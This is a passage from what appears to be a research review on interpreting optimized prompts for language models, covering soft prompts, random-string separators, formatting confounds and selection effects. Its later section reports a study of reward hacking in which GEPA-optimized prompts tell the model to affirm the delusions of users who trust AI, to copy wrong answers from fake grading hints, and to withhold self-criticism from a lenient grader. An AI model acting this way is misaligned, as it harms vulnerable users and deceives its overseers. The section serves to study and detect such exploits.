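The optimized version is a list of 19 words ending in a full stop. It starts with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and has "Tom" in the middle. The influence of "Tom" in this version is at most 0.74, compared with 16.2 for the full stop and 2.8 for "Bee", even though a reader would probably pick out "Tom" as what the two prompts have in common. Either "Tom" has no effect and the search happened to leave it in, or other words make a story about Tom likely enough without it. Deleting one token at a time can't distinguish these explanations,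 but deleting "Tom" together with each of the other words in turn might.

Deleting a token removes its content, but it also shortens the prompt and moves the tokens on either side closer together, and Pythia's attention depends on the distance between tokens. This may be why so many fillers can't be deleted even though hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace them. The prompt may work only if some token fills that position, or if two other tokens stay a certain distance apart. A deletion test alone would have made these fillers look like keywords.

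The high influence of a final full stop has a similar explanation. Without it, the model may continue the same sentence instead of starting a new one, and another word becomes the last token. Part of the score therefore reflects this change in where the prompt ends. Replacing the full stop with other punctuation would show how much of the effect depends on ending the sentence.

Replacing a token keeps the prompt's length the same, but the new token adds its own content. Trying thousands of replacements, as in the filler experiment, reduces the risk that an effect comes from one unlucky choice. With soft prompts, researchers can set a vector to zero, but this isn't neutral either, because the position still takes some attention away from the rest of the input.

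### Differences that are easy to detect

A probe can also check whether the model processes optimized prompts differently from ordinary ones. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* compared readable prompts with their unreadable counterparts. For each layer, the researchers ranked the individual numbers, or features, in the last token's activations by how much their averages differed between the two kinds of prompt. Classifiers that used only the top features could tell the two kinds apart with high accuracy.

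The same method did little better than chance at telling readable prompts from random ones. This is surprising, since random prompts don't resemble English either, but it suggests that the classifiers were not simply detecting odd text. They could still have been detecting odd endings, because the activations at the last position largely reflect which token is there, especially in the early layers. For example, one readable prompt in the study ends with a full stop, while its twin ends with a single token made up of a question mark, a closing parenthesis and a full stop.

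The researchers expected the distinctive features to matter more to the unreadable prompts. To test this, they set the top features in a layer to zero and measured the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens before and after. Zeroing these features had a larger effect than zeroing random ones, but in most layers it affected readable and unreadable prompts about equally. In some models, the first and last layers were exceptions.

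So the features that identify an unreadable prompt are mostly general ones that the model also relies on for ordinary text. They can still be used to flag suspicious prompts before the model answers, which is one use the study proposes. But it is harder to interpret a prompt from them, because the most noticeable difference between two prompts may have nothing to do with how either one works.

However, the test doesn't fully settle whether the differences themselves matter. Setting a feature to zero removes it for both kinds of prompt, and removing some features may degrade any output. A more direct test would set the features in an unreadable prompt to the values they typically have in readable prompts. If the outputs stayed the same, they wouldn't depend on the difference.

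Kervadec and colleagues found a similar problem with trained vectors. A linear classifier could distinguish handwritten prompts, searched tokens and trained vectors using the activations from any layer of their OPT models. They then looked for units that were typical of one type of prompt and had a strong estimated effect on the output. The units typical of handwritten prompts responded to ordinary words such as "why" and "really", while those typical of trained vectors responded to code fragments, rows of slashes and other symbols.

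The vectors made the model recall ordinary facts, although this result, taken literally, would mean that they are about computer code. Kervadec's group say they don't know how these units help to produce the right answer. They estimated the units' effects from gradients instead of switching the units off, so the units may matter less than they appear to.

### Removing vectors from a soft prompt

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *XPrompt*, tried to find out how much of a soft prompt is necessary. They trained 20 vectors for a T5 model with three billion weights and multiplied each vector Pᵢ by a switch γᵢ, which is 1 to keep the vector and 0 to remove it. They scored each vector's importance by

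Iᵢ = average of |∂L/∂γᵢ|

over the training data, where L is the loss. A low score means that turning the switch down slightly hardly changes the loss. They removed low-scoring vectors, cut the remaining ones into 16 pieces each, removed low-scoring pieces, and trained what was left again.

On RTE, a task about whether one text follows from another, Ma and colleagues kept 512 of the prompt's 40,960 numbers, the equivalent of a quarter of one vector. Accuracy rose from 89.2% to 92.8%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, keeping 71% of the numbers raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0%. These gains are less certain than they look, because Ma and colleagues tried several pruning levels and reported validation results for the best checkpoint. The RTE gain is also only 10 of 277 questions.

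The other 99% of the RTE prompt may still have had content, because the remaining numbers were trained further after the pruning and could have taken over what the removed parts used to do. The result shows that a very small prompt can be enough for the task, as Lester and colleagues had already found with a single vector in the largest T5. The importance score can also underrate redundant vectors. In the example with two vectors of 3 points each, slightly weakening either would change nothing, so both would score zero, and someone pruning by score might remove both at once.

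The control experiments show that the choice of parts mattered. When Ma's group kept and retrained only the parts they had meant to discard, the prompt did worse than every other version. A new prompt trained at the reduced length did worse on average than both the full prompt and one with randomly chosen parts removed, so the advantage didn't come just from using a shorter prompt.

### Moving a prompt to another task

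In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whole soft prompts on tasks they weren't trained for. Across 17 tasks of six types, the prompts generally transferred well to tasks of the same type. In the 11-billion-parameter T5, a prompt trained on restaurant reviews did better on laptop reviews than one trained on a smaller set of laptop reviews. On tasks of a different type, prompts often did no better than random vectors.

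The restaurant prompt evidently carries something more general than how to judge restaurants. But tasks of the same type probably share answer words, so a prompt that mainly makes "positive" and "negative" more likely could also transfer between them.

Su and colleagues then asked what two prompts have in common when one can replace the other. They ran each prompt without any input text and recorded which feed-forward units switched on in the top three layers. In RoBERTa, the overlap in these units had a rank correlation of 0.50 with how well a prompt transferred, compared with 0.45 for the best measure based on the prompts' vectors. In T5, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.34. They conclude that the model's response to a prompt matters more than the position of its vectors, but the difference in correlation is small in both models.

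Su's group suspects that the overlap was less informative in T5 because larger models have more redundant units. Two prompts could then do the same job through different units, and comparing their active units would make them look more different than they are. When the group counted only the units that three separately trained prompts for a task all activated, the correlation in T5 rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

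Properties of the vectors can also predict performance without revealing any content. In *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and one measure of how a prompt's vectors are spread out, but the spread would not help tell one instruction from another.

### Breaking a learned prompt into concepts

A more ambitious approach is to break a prompt's effect into named concepts. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, tried this with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same embedding space. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the closest text, such as "A photo of a dog". They used an existing method that starts with the vectors for "A photo of a" and trains them on labelled pictures, while keeping the class name as ordinary words.

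They took the final embedding z of the whole text before and after training and approximated each as a mixture of 10,000 common words. If C contains the embeddings of those words and w the weight of each one, the method minimizes

½‖Cw − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁

with no negative weights. They centered and rescaled the embeddings first. The first term rewards a close match, and the second pushes most of the weights to zero.

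On average across 11 sets of images, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words stayed in the top ten after training. For satellite pictures of annual crop land, "farmland" and "crops" fell out of the top 100, while "defend" and "baseman" rose into the top ten. Even so, training raised accuracy on the satellite pictures by 60.3 percentage points. For a Fiat convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "typewriter" moved up.

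It is more likely that the dictionary has no good words for what changed than that the prompt now makes CLIP look for baseball players in fields. Kamiya and colleagues note that the dictionary may have few terms suited to satellite pictures, and that words with similar embeddings can replace one another in the solution. "Baseman" also rose for pictures of lined textures, which have nothing to do with farmland. Its embedding may happen to lie in a direction that training often moves prompts toward.

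The top ten words are also a small part of the full description, which needs about 450 words to reconstruct a learned prompt's embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Kamiya's group didn't measure how much of the match comes from the first ten. Larger changes in the word weights tended to accompany larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.64), but with only 11 sets of images, the satellite pictures could account for much of the correlation. Breaking down several prompts trained on the same task from different random seeds would show which words recur.

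Kamiya and colleagues also describe PatchSAE, a 2025 method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. Its results suggested that prompt training adjusts visual features CLIP already has rather than creating new ones, similar to the result for RoBERTa's units. Many of the features were hard to name, but the PatchSAE researchers tested their influence by masking them. Kamiya's group ran no such test. They could do so by removing the "baseman" component from the learned embedding and checking whether CLIP still recognizes crop land.

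## Could length, formatting or selection explain the effect?

An optimized prompt adds tokens to the input, sets a layout, often shows what form the answer should take, and can change how much the model writes. A search also selected it from many candidates. Any of these factors could raise a score even if the model never acts on the instruction that a reader sees in the prompt.

### Extra tokens and layout

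A longer prompt could help by giving the model more computation before it answers, because the model computes a new vector at every position. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) lists several studies in which long runs of meaningless tokens improved performance. But *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports effects on multiplication that range from a slight gain to near-total failure, depending on the filler, so random tokens are not a neutral control for length.

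Longer prompts aren't better in general. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the largest gain didn't come from the longest prompt. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), Gong and Wen compared 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from the logs of one optimizer, run with five models including GPT-5.2. On tasks that involve following a sequence of steps, the change in accuracy was 6.0 points worse for revisions that added redundant or irrelevant text than for other revisions. On commonsense questions, it was 3.2 points better, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the study's 60 comparisons.

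Layout can matter far more than length. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the meaning of the instruction and solved examples the same. With ten layouts per task, the best and worst differed by a median of 7.5 percentage points. When they searched 320 layouts with Llama 2 70B, the largest gap was 87.6 points.

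In one task, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would have given 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model toward wrong answers rather than just confusing it. If an optimizer had removed the colons while also rewording the instruction, a reader would probably have credited the new wording for the gain.

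Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt layout that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. They could also identify the layout from the model's last-layer activations with at least 98% accuracy. A probe that separates optimized prompts from ordinary ones could therefore be detecting only layout.

These models date from 2023 or earlier. *GA-Agent* (2026) found much less sensitivity to formatting in a more recent test, where a language model chooses the settings for an evolutionary search that designs controllers, such as one for an aircraft's pitch. Four prompts with the same content but different layouts had success rates within 7.5 percentage points of each other, and plain prose and the original formatting both reached 100%. The paper attributes the performance mainly to the content, but the comparison can't measure the content's contribution because the content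 never varied.

### Random strings that rival optimized prompts

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, tested how well a prompt can perform with no meaning. They studied the separator, the text between an input and its answer, such as "Answer:" in "This is a good movie. Answer: positive".

They drew 160 strings of random tokens, scored each one on 64 labelled examples, and tested the best one on separate examples. One winning string for film reviews was "cancell BlakesteamappsGr". They did this on nine text-classification datasets with eight models, putting one solved example before each input to show what an answer looked like. The table gives average accuracy over the nine datasets for seven of the models, the last three of which are trained to follow instructions.

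| Model | "Answer:" | Random string, not selected | Best of 160 random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5% | 46.9% | 62.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3% | 45.1% | 61.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4% | 60.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2% | 76.3% | 81.9% |

On average, the selected random strings were about 10% better than "Answer:" in relative terms. They came within 1% of OPRO, a method in which a language model proposes new separators after seeing how earlier ones scored. Lu's group also had a language model write candidates after reading three training examples, so that they could be relevant to the task. These candidates improved on random tokens by only 0.9%.

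Lu and colleagues conclude that an effective prompt doesn't have to be readable or relevant. That seems right for these models, but the middle column shows that without selection, random tokens did worse than "Answer:" on every model in the table. The gain came from choosing the best of 160, so the best of 160 handwritten separators would have been a fairer comparison than "Answer:" alone.

The gain held up on separate test examples, so luck alone doesn't explain it. Each winning string must have helped, though usually only on its own dataset. On GPT-2 XL, the winners for single datasets averaged 49% to 59% across all nine datasets, compared with 59% for "Answer:". This may be because a string shifts each label's probability regardless of the input, and some shifts happen to correct a bias the model already has. A different dataset would then need a different string.

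The three instruction-following models gained 1.3 to 2.7 points, while the two GPT-2 models gained more than 11. Random separators are therefore a strong rival explanation for gains on older models, but a weaker one for gains on models people now use.

### Learning what an answer looks like

Some of a prompt's effect may come from the answer words it uses. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, separated these words from the instruction in a task of deciding whether one text follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates. Some were proper instructions, such as "Can we infer that", and some were misleading, such as "is this a sports news?" Others put an irrelevant sentence about cooking between the two texts, or nothing at all.

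In "Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?", Webson and Pavlick trained several models to judge whether one text implies another, using up to 256 examples with each template. They put examples in GPT-3's prompt instead of training it. The models learned as quickly with irrelevant sentences as with proper instructions, but generally did far worse when nothing separated the two texts. For these models, having some text between the two apparently mattered more than what it meant.

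The answer words mattered more than the template. When ALBERT, the smallest model, was trained on 32 examples with a proper instruction, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered its median accuracy by 22.2 points. Another model, T0, learned substantially faster from an irrelevant question with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". This makes it more plausible that part of AutoPrompt's gain came from its choice of answer words.

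Training on examples makes this a weak test of whether models follow instructions, because a model can work out the task from the answers after a few dozen labelled pairs. But without any examples, T0++, the version trained on the most instruction datasets, did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind of template. Even so, it was 78% accurate when asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the question as asked would have always answered yes and scored 52.7%.

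In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar role for answer format in a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran six optimizers on four tasks, three times each. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimized prompt scored lower than an unoptimized prompt. The exception was HelpSteer2, where all six optimizers improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. This task requires the model to judge responses against a rubric and give the result in JSON, a structured data format.

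Haiku can write in the JSON format but answers in ordinary prose by default. The three best optimizers all arrived at prompts with the same structure, which suggests that the improvement depended on the format. Zhang and colleagues expect optimization to help whenever a model can produce a required format but doesn't do so unprompted. They base this on one successful task. With a second model, Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six optimizers improved performance on that task. A prompt that asked only for the JSON format would show how much of the 6.8 points the format explains.

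### Longer outputs and the grader

A prompt can also raise scores by changing how much the model writes. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested three optimizers, including GEPA, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The starting prompt told Claude Haiku 4.5 to respond with a JSON object and nothing else. The score was exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

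With an output limit of 1,024 tokens, exact match rose from 19.3% to between 54.9% and 63.9%. The model also reasoned before giving the JSON object in 26% to 62% of its outputs, compared with 2.7% under the initial prompt. The scoring program used the first JSON object it found, so the extra text did not lower the score. The prompts may therefore have raised exact match by making the model reason before answering, whatever other instructions they contained.

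Han and Kim didn't test the effect of the reasoning separately, but their figures suggest it can't explain the whole gain. With TextGrad, one of the optimizers, only 25.7% of outputs began with reasoning, while exact match rose by 35.6 points. If reasoning was equally common on the scored questions, at least 9.9 of those points came from something else.

The form of the answers could explain the effect. Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer with extra words, and the initial prompt allowed answers of up to 20 words. This would also explain why exact match roughly doubled on SQuAD 2.0, from 35% to between 72% and 78%, even though its questions need only a single passage. Scoring the same answers with a measure that tolerates extra words would test this explanation.

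The output limit changed which optimizer scored highest. With a 200-token limit, the model was often cut off before it reached the answer, and MIPROv2's prompts had the lowest exact match of the three optimizers, at 40.6%. With the higher limit, the same prompts had the highest, at 63.9%. A grader or a limit that favored brevity would have had the opposite bias, and could have raised the score of the phrase "lack answer" because it made Gemma's answers shorter.

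Words that trigger longer reasoning don't need a suitable meaning in English. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in a model's training data. Afterward, "Think duck duck goose" elicited reasoning about as well as the original phrase. A person who saw only the prompt couldn't guess this effect, because it depends on what followed those words in training. In an ordinary model, "step by step" may also work only through this kind of association, but there the association matches what the words mean to a reader.

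### The best of many prompts

Even if every candidate prompt is useless, one of them will get the highest score. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate how high that score should be. Their maximum random baseline is the average score of the best of t classifiers that only guess. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right. The best of t independent guessers then gets exactly k right with probability

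F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ

Take ten prompts and a test of four yes-or-no questions. A single guesser gets all four right with probability 1/16, so the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.476. The chance that the best gets exactly three right is (15/16)¹⁰ − (11/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.501, and the chance that it gets only two is about 0.024. The average best score is

4(0.476) + 3(0.501) + 2(0.024) ≈ 3.45

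That is 86% accuracy from prompts that are each right half the time. With 100 questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average 57.5%.

Yauney and Mimno tested six models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 sets of solved examples. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best score was above the usual chance level. In 56 of those 255 (22%), it was no better than the best score from the same number of random guessers.

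The baseline applies to scores on the same questions used to pick the winner. Lu and colleagues used separate questions for most of their results, but probably not for an extra experiment on school mathematics problems. In that experiment, Mistral 7B solved 37.8% of problems with an average random string, 38.3% with "Let's think step by step", and 47.3% with the best of up to 160 random strings. Lu and colleagues describe selecting and evaluating the strings on a subset of the test data, and the reported scores are consistent with a subset of 64 problems. If all 160 strings were equally good and their results were independent, the best would score about 54% on average. The results aren't independent, because some problems are hard whatever the string, so luck would add less than that, but it could still easily account for the best string's 9.5-point lead over the average.

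Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used a method that accounts for shared hard questions. They tested 36 prompts that asked Gemma 3 12B whether online comments were toxic. They grouped the comments into eight groups by the identity mentioned, and scored each prompt by its accuracy on its worst group. They then drew 4,000 new samples from the test comments. In each sample, they subtracted every prompt's measured advantage over the starting prompt, so that any remaining differences were noise, and recorded the largest remaining gain.

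The best of the 36 prompts gained 1.9 points. Selection can explain this, since noise alone gave the best prompt an average gain of 2.7 points. On another task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, which selection cannot explain because noise gave a gain of 1.4.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Bohe Chen, 2026) tested a simple selection procedure that shows a language model a few random training examples, asks it to write a prompt, and keeps whichever prompt scores best on a small validation set. The procedure doesn't analyze mistakes or revise earlier prompts. With GPT-4.1-mini, it averaged 61.14% over six benchmarks, the same as GEPA. Each method scored higher on some benchmarks, with GEPA six points ahead on HotpotQA, and the results come from single runs. Still, the tie suggests that a high score is little evidence that GEPA's written analysis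 of mistakes was responsible. *MAGE* (2026) found that, with only 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every optimizer that revises prompts from such analysis.

Selection also inflates the scores seen during optimization. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, Chen's winning prompt scored 96.7% on validation questions and 51.5% on test questions. Chen attributes such gaps partly to a winner's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring candidate to have been lucky. The budget would allow 20 prompts to be tried on 30 questions each. If all 20 had a true accuracy of 51.5%, the highest score among them would average only about 68%, so the validation questions were probably also much easier than the test questions, or of a different kind.

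### Gains that seem to come from content

Chen's study also has one of the clearer cases where a prompt's content seems to matter. In PUPA, a model has to remove private details from a user's request before passing it to another model. Chen's procedure found a prompt with one general rule about what to remove, and this prompt raised the score from 80.8% to 94.1%. GEPA's prompt, which was about four times as long and had many special exceptions, scored 90.1%, so extra length can't explain why Chen's prompt scored higher. Keeping the layout and swapping in an unrelated rule would test whether the rule itself raised the score.

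Marchenko and Somov ran a control of this kind for toxicity. A prompt can gain accuracy just by making the model more likely to call a comment toxic, without helping it tell toxic comments from harmless ones. To check for this, they wrote 11 versions of the starting prompt that changed only the rule for uncertain cases. On Amharic comments, where Gemma initially did worst, one of GEPA's prompts was 5.1 points more accurate than the best of these versions. It caught more toxic comments with almost the same false-alarm rate, so it did more than make the model more likely to call comments toxic.

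Two prompts for toxicity and two for contradictions significantly improved Gemma's accuracy on its weakest group, but none of the four improvements held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. Each of the contradiction prompts significantly lowered accuracy on at least one of these models. If the prompts had explained toxicity or contradiction better, the other models should have benefited too. Marchenko and Somov suspect that the prompts fit Gemma's particular errors. A prompt could do that by giving an instruction that corrects a mistake only Gemma makes, or by using wording that affects Gemma for reasons a reader can't see.

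### A table of controls

Suppose that someone tests an optimized prompt for classifying reviews along with three controls, and gets these invented results.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No prompt | 60% |
| Random tokens, same length as the full prompt | 66% |
| Layout and answer format, without the instruction | 70% |
| Full prompt | 74% |

The full prompt gains 14 points. Random tokens account for six of them and the format for another four, which leaves four for the instruction. Without the controls, all 14 would seem to come from the instruction.

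This subtraction is valid only if the effects of the instruction and the format are additive. Checking that requires a condition with the instruction but not the format, which the table doesn't include. All four versions below have the same length, with random tokens added where needed.

| | No format | Format |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 66% | 70% |
| Instruction | x | 74% |

If x is 70%, the instruction adds four points with or without the format, and the subtraction was right. If x is 66%, the instruction does nothing by itself and helps only when the format is there too. If x is 74%, the instruction adds eight points by itself and the format then contributes nothing further, so the first table understated what the instruction can do. The interaction, meaning the part of the effect that depends on the combination, is

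(74 − 70) − (x − 66) = 70 − x

Running all four versions at two lengths would also show whether the effect of length adds to the other effects. Each condition should use several random strings, since a single string may be unusually good or bad. The test set also has to be large. If each condition used a separate set of 1,000 reviews, the standard error of the interaction would be about three points, so a true interaction of four points would be hard to detect. Using the same reviews in every condition usually reduces the error.

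The effect of formatting can depend on what the prompt says. Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation had a large effect with irrelevant templates but seemingly little with proper instructions. Logs of past optimization runs are a poor substitute for experiments that vary features separately and in combination, because optimizers often change several features of a prompt in the same revision, as Gong and Wen point out.

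Zhang and colleagues ran a larger crossed design on systems in which one model call passes its response to another. They wrote ten prompts for each call and tested all 100 combinations on 30 questions. The interaction between the two prompts was never statistically significant and accounted for at most 2.2% of the variation in scores. The same design could test ten instructions with ten formats. Their result doesn't show that instructions and formats have additive effects, because the prompts were in two separate calls.

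Length and format are confounds only for a claim about something else. A gain from the answer format counts against the claim that a prompt tells the model to judge sentiment, but it supports the claim that the prompt tells the model to answer in JSON. "Judge the response against a rubric and answer in JSON" may be a faithful description of the best HelpSteer2 prompts. Similarly, researchers trained Gemma's new word for short answers to produce brevity, so brevity was the intended effect. In the invented example, someone who claimed that the prompt tells the model to "classify the review and answer in this format" could count the format's four points as part of the instruction's effect, for a total of eight out of 14 if the effects add up.

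## Can an optimized prompt in plain English be taken at its word?

An optimized prompt written by a language model is readable, but the model that receives it may not do what the text says. The search kept the text because it scored well, and the model may ignore parts of it or react to only a few words.

GEPA gives some reason to think optimized prompts can be read literally. In GEPA, one model (the optimizer) rewrites the prompt for another model (the executor) that does the task. The executor's weights never change, so the optimizer can influence it only through text.

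The optimizer can state a rule only if it detects the rule in the examples. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a text-only optimizer never named the hidden favorite animal. They also tried an instruction that was visible in the data, which was to write only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7. The same kind of optimizer stated that rule in all five runs.

### Prompts that state an exploit

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used GEPA to study reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They built three environments with flawed rewards:

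- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a fake piece of grading code. On those questions the model earns the reward by giving the wrong answer. On the rest it has to be right.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, a user asks about a delusional idea, and notes on past conversations show whether this user trusts AI uncritically. Agreeing earns the reward with trusting users, and a sensible reply earns it with skeptical ones.
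- In Word Chain, the model links two words through set phrases like "fast food" and then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader, another language model, reads this list too, so admitting flaws can lower the score.

The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same model by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For responses that used the exploit, they then had GPT-5 judge whether the exploit appeared in GEPA's prompt or, for the trained models, in the reasoning written before the answer.

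Among models that used the exploit often, the prompts stated it more consistently than the reasoning did in all three environments. In Word Chain, the rate was 93% for most of the prompts and 1% for the reasoning. In Targeted Sycophancy, it was 45% for the reasoning of the models that used the exploit most. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that this would rise to about 75% with a newer judge, Claude Opus 5, which would still be lower than the rate for the prompts.

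Two choices in the experiments favored the prompts. Three of the four versions of GEPA told the optimizer to write any exploit it found into the prompt, and the 93% figure comes from those three. Only one Word Chain run without that instruction led to frequent use of the exploit, and its figure was 32%. Biddulph and Carroll also chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning. They don't expect prompts to be more revealing than reasoning for complex exploits, such as those in programming tasks.

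### Deleting the exploit

The highest-scoring prompt for Targeted Sycophancy explicitly describes the behavior. It instructs Qwen to classify the user as one of two types based on their history. For someone who "Trusts AI blindly", Qwen should act as "The Validator", open with a word like "Absolutely", cite subjects such as quantum physics, and "NEVER" debunk or doubt the user's belief. For a skeptical user, Qwen should act as "The Grounding Guide", sympathize, explain that there is no credible evidence, and recommend a professional.

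Qwen's behavior fits this description. It agreed with 92% of the trusting users, and its average reward was 0.83 out of 1. Trusting users made up half of the examples. Even if Qwen scored perfectly on those, it must have averaged at least 0.66 on the skeptical half, where agreeing lowers the score, so it must have treated the two groups differently.

Biddulph and Carroll tried to remove an exploit by having Gemini 3 Pro delete the parts of a prompt that described it, a step they call sanitization. In all three environments, this reduced use of the exploit and raised the "true" reward, a score closer to what they wanted. In Word Chain, the share of responses without honest self-criticism fell from 47% to 25%. These results are better evidence than the prompt's wording alone because they show that the behavior depended on the deleted text.

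Biddulph and Carroll had told Gemini which exploit to look for, however. When they asked it only to remove strategies that exploit flaws in the scoring, the results were similar in two environments, but in Word Chain the rate fell only to 43%. Gemini kept instructions like "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to anyone who doesn't know that every user in Word Chain asks for a critique.

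One of the published Word Chain prompts still seems to contain a different exploit after sanitization. It describes phrases such as "The car" as "acceptable and high-scoring", although users ask for set phrases whose meaning goes beyond the individual words. Half of the true reward comes from the same lenient grader, so it would not reveal this exploit, but a careful person reading the prompt could notice it.

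### Phrases that work indirectly

Sanitization sometimes left phrases that encouraged the exploit without describing it. One prompt called the executor "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made Qwen copy the answer from the fake grading code more often. Another told Qwen to use jargon like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which reads as style advice but led Qwen to support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

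In an earlier version of Word Chain, some prompts told Qwen never to use a weak link and always to make the chain three words long. When Qwen couldn't do both, it typically used a weak link without saying that it was weak. Neither instruction mentions hiding anything. Biddulph and Carroll consider such cases rare and expect a careful reader to notice the odd instruction. Noticing it is probably easier for someone who already knows the exploit.

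One of the shortened prompts has a similar gap between wording and behavior. In this version of Hinted MMLU, the hint is a message claiming to reveal the correct answer. The prompt tells Qwen to look for such a message and, if there is one, to write its final answer in a certain format. The original prompt also told Qwen to use the letter from the message. The shortened one omits that instruction, so its text is literally a rule about formatting.

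Its average reward was still 0.85. Questions without a hint can contribute at most 0.5 of that, so Qwen must have given the hinted wrong answer on at least 70% of the questions with a hint. The prompt uses the same placeholder for the letter in the message and the letter in the answer, which may have worked as an instruction to copy the letter. Qwen may also tend to copy such letters without being instructed to.

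### What the text leaves out

An optimized prompt need not mention what the model already does. In the earlier version of Word Chain, Qwen rarely criticized its own answers whatever the prompt was, so GEPA's prompts didn't have to discourage self-criticism. A reader could correctly find no exploit in one of these prompts and wrongly conclude that the model wouldn't use one.

A prompt may also fail to capture everything a model can learn from a reward. In two of the three environments, no prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached. Prompts don't always fall short, since Agrawal and colleagues had found that GEPA outperformed reinforcement learning by an average of 6% over six tasks. But when a prompt does fall short, we can't learn from it what the trained model does differently.

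The missing part may be possible to put into words. When Biddulph and Carroll showed the optimizer responses from a model trained by reinforcement learning, the average reward in Word Chain rose by 0.18, so at least some of the gap existed because the search had failed. Reinforcement learning had also used 20 to 160 times as many runs of the executor as the optimizer.

### Instructions without an effect

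A prompt can describe an exploit that the model doesn't carry out. Of the 56 Hinted MMLU prompts that led to the exploit at most 20% of the time, 30 clearly described it. In most of these 30 cases, the hint was an earlier answer by the assistant, and the prompt instructed Qwen to repeat it. But the user's message included an instruction not to anchor on the previous response, and Qwen often followed that instead. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's instruction, the average reward under one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

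The optimized prompts that Han and Kim tested still contained an instruction to output only a JSON object, although the model often reasoned first. The instruction stayed in the prompts because breaking it didn't lower the score.

Other instructions match the behavior but don't cause it. To find them, Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini divide a prompt into small pieces, remove different combinations, and keep the versions with the best balance of length and reward. In every environment, they could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward. The shorter versions still stated the exploit.

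One prompt for the fake grading code shrank from 742 characters to 208, and its reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. The cut removed the instruction to work out the correct answer when there is no code. Qwen must still have correctly answered at least 74% of the questions without code, since perfect scores on the other half would add only 0.5 to the reward. The deleted instruction accurately described what Qwen did, but Qwen mostly did the same without it.

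Optimizers also differ in the prompts they tend to produce. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* found that prompts from the same optimizer had similar contents whichever model they were for. GEPA's prompts contained long chess instructions, formatting rules and a role for the model to play, while those from another optimizer, SIMBA, emphasized examples and chess advice. So a sentence that gives the model a role may reflect what GEPA tends to write more than anything the model needs.

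Sensible-sounding advice can even coincide with lower scores. In the logs that Gong and Wen analyzed, revisions that asked for clear or brief answers scored 8.3 points lower on logic tasks than other revisions, though other changes in the same revisions could explain the difference.

Readers can easily credit the wrong part of a long prompt for its results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examined a GEPA prompt that improved scores on mathematics problems. The prompt contains a few mathematical reminders, such as a link between determinants and areas, but most of it describes which answers the scoring program accepts, for example 12π rather than 37.7. The records contained no case of GEPA correcting faulty mathematical reasoning.

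### Longer prompts and changed requests

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (*PrefPO*, 2026) measured how far optimized prompts drift from the original request. They separately optimized 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. They compared TextGrad with their own method, PrefPO, in which a language model compares the outputs of two prompts and rewrites the prompt with the worse outputs.

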